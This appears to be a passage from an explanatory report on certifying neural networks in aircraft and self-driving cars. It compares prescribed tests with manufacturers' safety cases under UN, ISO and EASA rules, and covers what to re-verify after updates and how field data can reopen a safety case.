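- **A second, different design:** the system combines dissimilar components so that the network itself needs only level D. This may be hard to use in Europe, where EASA does not lower a network's level merely because it is part of a larger system.
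- **Neuron coverage:** this would replace code coverage, but most studies have found that it says little about errors.
- **Simulated scenarios:** statistical methods would choose the cases.
- **A runtime monitor:** it would flag inputs that push neurons outside their normal range.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report published in June, also finds current methods inadequate. It calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in models, new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. The work ended in September 2024, so the report does not assess later drafts of ED-324.

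Developers can also argue from three general properties instead of a list of objectives. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, apply this approach to an imaginary level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. The properties are intent (the requirements describe what people actually need), correctness (the product meets them) and innocuity (anything else the product does is harmless). Innocuity is especially useful for neural networks, which can learn behaviour that nobody asked for. For example, the city car might brake for a person on a poster. The FAA sponsored this research but has not adopted it as policy.

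### What the road rules ask for

Three ISO documents apply to the safety of neural networks in cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in the weights. It requires a safety case, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a network that does not recognise a person in a wheelchair. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI, including requirements on data and how to build the assurance argument. These are industry standards, and meeting them does not by itself give a manufacturer permission to sell a car.

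On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Neither covers an emergency braking system in a car with a human driver.

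UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor and report performance after launch. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks vehicle rules, adds that manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road tests and document a full safety case. For the city car, showing that the test environment is credible would mean comparing simulated and real detection distances before relying on simulated results.

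Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation fails if "more than one-fifth of the Contracting Parties" object, and otherwise takes effect around 30 January 2027. Its guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027.

### Prescribed tests or manufacturers' safety cases

The UN rules depart from the usual way of approving cars. Japan's representative said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). By contrast, UN Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking, prescribes track tests in which a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h and limits the speed at which the car may hit it.

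Prescribed tests are the same for every manufacturer, outsiders can repeat them, and the authority doesn't have to trust the company's choice of evidence. But they cover few situations, and developers can tune a car to pass them. The dummy moves at 1.4 metres per second, while the city car must also detect people running at 3 metres per second. A handful of runs also can't establish a low failure rate.

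A safety case can cover the specific design and its whole operational design domain, including timing and remote assistance. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft rules avoided setting a single performance figure. However, the manufacturer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and benefits from approval, so it may overlook reasons the claim could be false. Assessors need enough expertise to find those reasons, and two assessors may reach different decisions.

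Governments are still working out how to apply the new rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a British paper from September 2026 that found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provisions for assessing them. Japan has asked for a review of how the rules should treat systems in which one network does the entire driving task, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. China's own regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

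Waymo's school bus recall lends some support to each side. A prescribed test with a stopped school bus, repeated for every release, might have caught the August 2025 fault, but only if someone had thought to include other cars waiting behind the bus. A safety case would have had the same gap if its writers had not thought of that situation.

Prescribed tests are good at rejecting unsafe cars, but showing that a car has a low failure rate requires the broader evidence of a safety case. Authorities should therefore require both, and choose some of the tests themselves without announcing them in advance.

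### What to repeat after a change

An assurance case applies to one version of the system. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's approach, any change to the computer or development environment requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess, and earlier certification does not carry over automatically. For the city car, that analysis could start from this table:

| Change | Repeat | May still be valid |
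|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, same layout | accuracy, robustness, proofs, back-to-back tests, fault injection, monitor thresholds | hazard analysis, scenario set; timing bound, after a short check |
| New compiler or library | back-to-back tests, timing, proofs that depend on rounding | accuracy results, if no important decision changes |
| New processor or board | the same, plus interference, heat, power, fault injection and fallback tests | data requirements, scenario set |
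| New city or faster roads | operating conditions, time budget, scenario frequencies, accuracy | execution time, if the new scenes don't produce more boxes |

Retraining affects the most evidence because it can change all 7.5 million weights. A network that learns to detect pedestrians at dusk may become worse at detecting children. The team can test the new network on recorded encounters, which avoids another 250 hours of recording for every 3,000 encounters. But if developers study the failures and retrain until the network passes, those recordings become training material, and the team needs new ones for the final test.

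This makes frequent updates expensive. The Netherlands has proposed auditing a company's process for managing AI, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would save a lot of work, but an audit of the process cannot show whether a particular update is safe, so the tests in the first row of the table would still be necessary.

### How field data reopen a case

Once cars are in service, the team can check the assumptions in the case, such as how often low sun occurs, against what happens on the road. The surroundings can also change. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) gives the example of roads where a growing share of other vehicles drive themselves.

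The case should state in advance which results would reopen it. In 20,000 encounters, city cars failing at exactly the permitted rate would fail 20 times on average, and would fail 30 or more times only about 2% of the time. A team that counts 30 failures should therefore assume the claim is wrong until it can show otherwise. The number should be set before launch because withdrawing cars costs money, which gives the company a reason to wait for more data.

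Counting only crashes would be too slow, so regulators are also looking at earlier warning signs. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 study of human drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Neither measure would flag most violations like those in Austin, so the team also needs reports from outside the company. The team should trace each confirmed report to the assumption it contradicts in the case.
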